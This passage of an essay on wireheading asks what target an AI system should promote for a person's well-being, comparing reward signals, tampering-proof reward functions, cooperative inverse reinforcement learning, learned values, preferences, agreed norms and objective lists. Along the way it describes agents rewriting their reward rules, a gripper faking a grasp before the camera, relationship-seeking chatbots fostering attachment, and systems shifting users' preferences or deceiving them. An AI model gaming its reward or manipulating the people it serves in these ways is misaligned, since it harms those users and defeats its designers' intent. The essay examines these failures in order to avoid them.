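A system can affect how people feel without electrodes. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If so, the algorithms raise their scores by changing how people feel, which is closer to the stimulated life than a model inflating its own grades would be.

An experiment with chatbots gives some evidence that people can become attached to a system that does them no good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and some participants used them for four weeks. The relationship-seeking models were appealing at first but became less so, while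 signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

This resembles the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge found in rats, and it suggests how training on approval could go wrong. Developers who trained a model on ratings from first conversations would probably have rewarded relationship-seeking, because its appeal declined only later. If they had trained it on whether people wanted to come back, they might have rewarded relationship-seeking even after the enjoyment faded. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, similarly says that training on people's preferences can miss failures like inappropriate agreement with the user. It says evaluations should check whether repeated conversations lead to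 regret or growing reliance on the model.

The comparison with brain stimulation is loose, however. The researchers set the models' behaviour directly and didn't train them on approval, so the trials don't show that approval training would produce the same result. The trials also found no benefit, which is weaker evidence than finding harm. The most appealing models were only moderately relationship-seeking, so a system that maximised appeal would have stopped well short of the extreme, whereas one that maximised a reward signal would keep increasing the current as long as the signal rose.

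A better test would be to train one copy of a model on users' immediate approval and another on an outside measure of how much it had helped them, then randomly assign people to use one or the other for several months. If the first copy got higher ratings but its users were no better off, or were worse off, that would be direct evidence of the gap Butlin worries about. The problem would still be mild in this case, since users could stop using the program and talk to a friend instead.

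## Whether the target can be repaired

If a designer banned brain surgery to stop an AI system from promoting human reward with electrodes, the ban would also stop the system from recommending deep brain stimulation to a patient with Parkinson's disease. It also wouldn't cover a drug that had the same effect as the electrodes. Most proposed repairs instead change what the system promotes.

### Judging by the reward function she has now

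The smallest change to the target is to score every outcome by the person's present reward function and give no credit for altering the signal. The system then scores sixty years of stimulation in bed, with good nursing, as the woman's brain would rate them at twenty-five. The nursing counts for 30 and the stimulation for nothing, so the ordinary life scores higher, at 120.

The idea comes from work on how to stop an AI system from tampering with its own reward. In the earlier example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent could raise its reward from 1 to 3 by rewriting its reward rule so that rocks counted in its favour. After the repair, the agent uses its current rule to score the result of rewriting it. The goal area would still hold two diamonds and one rock, so the score would still be 1 and the agent would gain nothing.

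Engineers can also protect an AI system's reward by keeping it out of the system's reach. Africa and Ting think wireheading requires this kind of design but most reward hacking doesn't. In one example of reward hacking, a robot gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped it. But a system that can arrange an operation on a person can reach her reward signals, so the scoring has to protect her.

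Scoring by the woman's present reward function solves the problem of the electrode but not that of a convincing illusion. If her reward function responds only to sights, sounds and touches, a simulated friend would satisfy it as well as a real one. Everitt and colleagues give virtual reality as a real example of feeding a reward function false inputs. They suggest basing an AI agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. An AI system looking after the woman would know that her friend was simulated, but this would lower the score only if her reward function depended on whether her friends were real.

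It is also hard to say what counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers if it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the reward function to end up correct. That definition requires a designer, and nobody designed the woman's brain. If we treat reproduction as the designer's purpose, contraception would count as tampering too.

Treatment for depression shows why the definition matters. In the earlier illustration, successful treatment raised how a friend's visit felt from −4.2 to 4. If we treat these feelings as rewards, a system that used the patient's present reward function would score the visit at −4.2 even after treatment. Treating her would not raise the score, so the system would not do it. It would also withhold painkillers for a broken leg, because they would not change the break itself.

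A designer could make an exception for changes that restore normal functioning. That would allow antidepressants but not an epidural in childbirth, which removes normal pain. Naltrexone, which some people take to overcome an opioid addiction, also changes what they find rewarding. Another test is whether the person's feelings still respond to how her life is going. Most treatments for depression would pass this test. The stimulated life would fail it, but so would a general anaesthetic, unless the designer allowed temporary effects. These exceptions are reasonable, but they rely on judgements about what is good for her, which the reward function was supposed to provide.

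### Treating reward as evidence

Another repair is to treat reward as evidence of what is good for the person rather than as the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot has to learn it from what the human does. If it sees her get coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

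In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot might then conclude that she cares mostly about staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

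The robot does better if it treats a person's behaviour as partly a message. The woman who wore out her finger on the dial of her stimulator also begged her family to limit her access to it. A system that used only her turning of the dial as evidence would infer that she wanted more current, but her pleas to her family are evidence against this.

The game does not specify the human's reward function. If it is the innate one, and the signal is what counts, a robot that learned it perfectly would still recommend the electrode. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the function never changes and that the human knows it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally, but its human is still fully informed. The woman deciding about the implant at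 twenty-five is not fully informed, because she has never felt the current.

The system also needs a theory of when signals mislead. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn one from data alone, because it never observes the true reward. The designer therefore has to supply the theory. Suppose a system starts with a 50% probability that stimulation is good for the woman. As in the earlier example with Bayes's rule, an honest signal is right nine times in ten and a rigged one is always strong. The table gives the probability that stimulation is good after a run of strong signals.

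| Strong signals in a row | Designer assumes the signals are honest | Designer allows a 50% chance that the current rigs them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.53 |

The system receives the same signals from the same brain whatever the designer assumes. If the designer assumes the signals are honest, two strong ones nearly settle the question. If the designer allows for rigging, the probability rises a little and then falls as strong signals accumulate, because honest signals would probably have included a weak one by then.

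Everitt and Hutter (2016) turn this kind of suspicion into a rule in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses rewards to infer which of several possible goals is the true one, but it can also interfere with its reward sensor. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to the goal of avoiding a loss and one-third to the goal of losing. Losing is worth −1 under the first goal and 1 under the second, so its expected value is −1/3, and the program should prefer a neutral position worth 0. But if it loses and rigs its sensor to report the maximum reward, it will then treat that reward as evidence that losing was the goal all along.

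Everitt and Hutter's rule allows an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe match those it would expect from its present beliefs about the true goal. The chess program assigns a probability of 1/3 to the claim that a defeat deserves full marks. If it predicts full marks with certainty, the two don't match, so the rule forbids the action. Similarly, the rule would stop a system from switching on the current if it was only half sure that stimulation was good for the woman but certain that her signal would be strong. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always rigged its reward. Under most settings, the rule left Everitt and Hutter's agent only with options that didn't rig the reward.

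The method requires the designer to know of some situations in which the signal is accurate. Two were enough in the simulation, but such situations are harder to find for a person, since saccharin, contraception and depression all separate the signal from what it normally indicates. The rule would also allow a painkiller only if the system gave as high a probability to relief being good for the person as to the drug working.

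Everitt and Hutter concede that the agent may still wirehead if one of its possible goals values the reward signal itself, since rigged rewards are always consistent with that goal. If the pleasure of stimulation is proportional to the strength of the signal, hedonism is very close to such a goal. A designer who leaves hedonism out of the possible goals prevents the system from ever discovering that hedonists are right, if they are. If the designer includes it, the system may choose stimulation once it gives hedonism enough weight.

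### Using what she has learned to value

People who avoid heroin even though they expect it to be rewarding are acting on their learned values, which *Reward Function Design* contrasts with the reward function. An AI system could promote a person's learned values instead of reward. The values the woman held at twenty-five would give the system no reason to implant the electrode.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether reward circuitry alone holds enough information about a person's values. Some argue that if we examined only this circuitry, we could tell that it responds strongly to heroin but not that the person avoids the drug. She avoids it because of what she has learned and how her brain has generalised from it. Some early rewards may also lead a child towards useful habits without being things the adult values for themselves.

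Others count the brain's learned estimates of value as part of the reward circuitry. When someone imagines withdrawal and stealing to pay for the next dose, her estimates for these outcomes are very low, which helps her decide against heroin. On this view, an adult's reward circuitry contains a good deal of information about her values, because years of experience have shaped it.

Part of this disagreement is about what to call reward circuitry. An innate reward function, as Butlin defines it, doesn't contain enough information to determine what a person cares about, since two people could share one and care about very different things. Learned estimates contain more, but they depend on what the person is thinking about. A woman might rate heroin highly when she imagines the first hour and badly when she imagines the following year. The system would also need information about what she expects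 to happen and what is likely to come to mind.

Learned values are also easy to change. Suppose the woman has learned a value of 20 for time with her friends and 0 for the current, and stimulation then brings a reward of 7 at every step. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, each step changes her estimate V for the current to 0.95V + 3.5. The estimate passes 20 on the seventh step and approaches 70. A system that promoted whatever values she had learned so far would have no reason to start the current, but after seven steps it would have a reason to leave it on.

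A designer could make the system serve only the values the woman had at twenty-five, but then it would not help her with Portuguese in middle age. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes discusses a similar choice for AI systems that learn as brains do. If learning keeps fitting a system's desires to its reward function, the system comes to exploit the function's errors, including by wireheading. If learning stops, the system has to apply old desires to new situations, and the outcome depends on when learning stopped. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such learning at a set time is too crude, and he has no complete solution.

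### Preferences and agreed norms

A system that promotes preferences can ask people what they want instead of reading values from their brains. But the woman might want the implant because she has misunderstood it, which is why some desire theorists count only informed desires. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss AI systems that would likewise promote informed preferences. Promoting informed preferences makes sense when someone changes her mind because she has learned something, such as how often the battery needs replacing. But if her values change because, for example, she has adapted to an addictive environment, her new preferences aren't better informed than the old ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the approach is less helpful.

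An AI system could cause such a change itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. The first one he is shown scores −100 and turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If a system adds up his satisfaction at each moment, the total is zero after the second and 100 after the third. The same arithmetic would apply to a woman who hated the idea of the operation but was delighted with every year of stimulation afterwards.

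Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences count, and find problems with all of them. If the system serves the preferences she ends up with, it can succeed by giving her ones that are easy to satisfy. If it serves only her initial preferences, it respects her refusal of the implant but can trap people in their early mistakes. A therapy chatbot might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because he approved of them when he arrived. A system following the same rule could also push someone whose greatest ambition was to be a poet into that life, and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

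The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would think the result at least as good as if the system did nothing. The woman at twenty-five could then veto the implant, but a woman who had come to love hers could also veto its removal. In Bob's case, the rule allows the system only to do nothing. The more ways a system can change someone, the more possible versions of her have a veto.

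Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics can describe influence we would welcome. An alcoholic might dread treatment but be grateful for it ever after, and the treatment would then get the same scores that make the implant look attractive. We therefore need a reason other than the scores to allow the treatment and forbid the implant.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all, partly because some people are sociopaths and sadists. This problem has little to do with the implant, but it is another reason to look beyond individual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate norms for AI systems to follow, suited to each system's role. Their ideal assistant helps a person make an informed choice and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It isn't certain what she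 values and doesn't try to optimise her life, so it would have no score to raise by stimulating her brain. If she asked about an implant, it could explain the evidence and suggest that she see a doctor.

It is less clear what people would agree the assistant should do if she still wanted the implant. Synofzik and Denys both refused patients' requests for happier settings, and their refusals remain controversial. People might also agree on a ban out of fear, which would be a serious mistake if hedonists are right.

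Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls an approach minimalist if it ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. Agreed norms suit this modest aim well. They could stop a system from stimulating the brains of millions of people before anyone knew whether it was good for them, but we couldn't use those norms to determine whether the stimulation was good.

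### Promoting a list of goods

A system could instead promote the goods on an objective list, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. It then couldn't raise its score just by changing what the woman wants. If it made her care only about the current, her life would still score badly for friendship.

Her overall score would depend on how the designer weighted the goods. On the earlier figures, a system that added up the goods would still choose the implant, by 420 to 220. To prevent this, the designer would have to require a minimum of each good or limit how far pleasure could make up for the others. The system might also learn to exploit poor measures. For instance, if the designer measured friendship by the number of contacts in the woman's phone, the system might fill the phone with contacts.

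The main objection to promoting the goods on a list is paternalism. Suppose that at sixty the woman is tired of Portuguese and wants to watch quiz shows every evening. A system that promoted knowledge might keep disabling her television. Defenders of the list can partly answer this objection. Some goods require her cooperation, since nobody can force her to be someone's friend, and Rice's list includes autonomy, so overriding her choices would lower the score. But if autonomy is only one good among several, enough knowledge could still outweigh it, and the system might deceive her into taking evening classes.

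The objection is weaker if the list only limits what a system may do without being asked. The system then wouldn't interfere with how she spends her evenings, but it couldn't start anything likely to make her lose all her friends. The remaining hard case is a well-informed woman who asks for the implant herself. On most objective lists she would be choosing a worse life, and the designer would have to decide whether the system should help her.

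The table compares the targets on the assumption that stimulation feels good.

| Target | Does the stimulated life score highly? | Can an AI system shift it? | Whose judgement does it rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Yes | Yes, by acting on the brain | The designer's, that a stronger signal is better |
| Present reward function | No, if the current counts as tampering | Not by altering the signal, but an illusion might satisfy it | The designer's, about what counts as tampering |
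| Reward as evidence | Only if the system trusts the signal or gives hedonism enough weight | Yes, if it can rig the evidence undetected | The designer's, about when signals mislead |
| Learned values | Not before the operation, but probably afterwards | Yes, through experience | Hers, at a time the designer chooses |
| Preferences | Not if she objects, but yes if she comes to want it | Yes, through persuasion, habit or stimulation | Hers, at a time the designer chooses |
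| Informed preferences | Only if she would want it when informed | Yes, if it can change her values | Hers, as the system reconstructs it |
| Agreed norms | They give lives no score | Yes, by influencing the people who negotiate them | That of everyone with a say in the agreement |
| List of goods | No, unless pleasure can outweigh the rest | Not by changing her desires, but it might exploit poor measures | That of whoever writes and weights the list |
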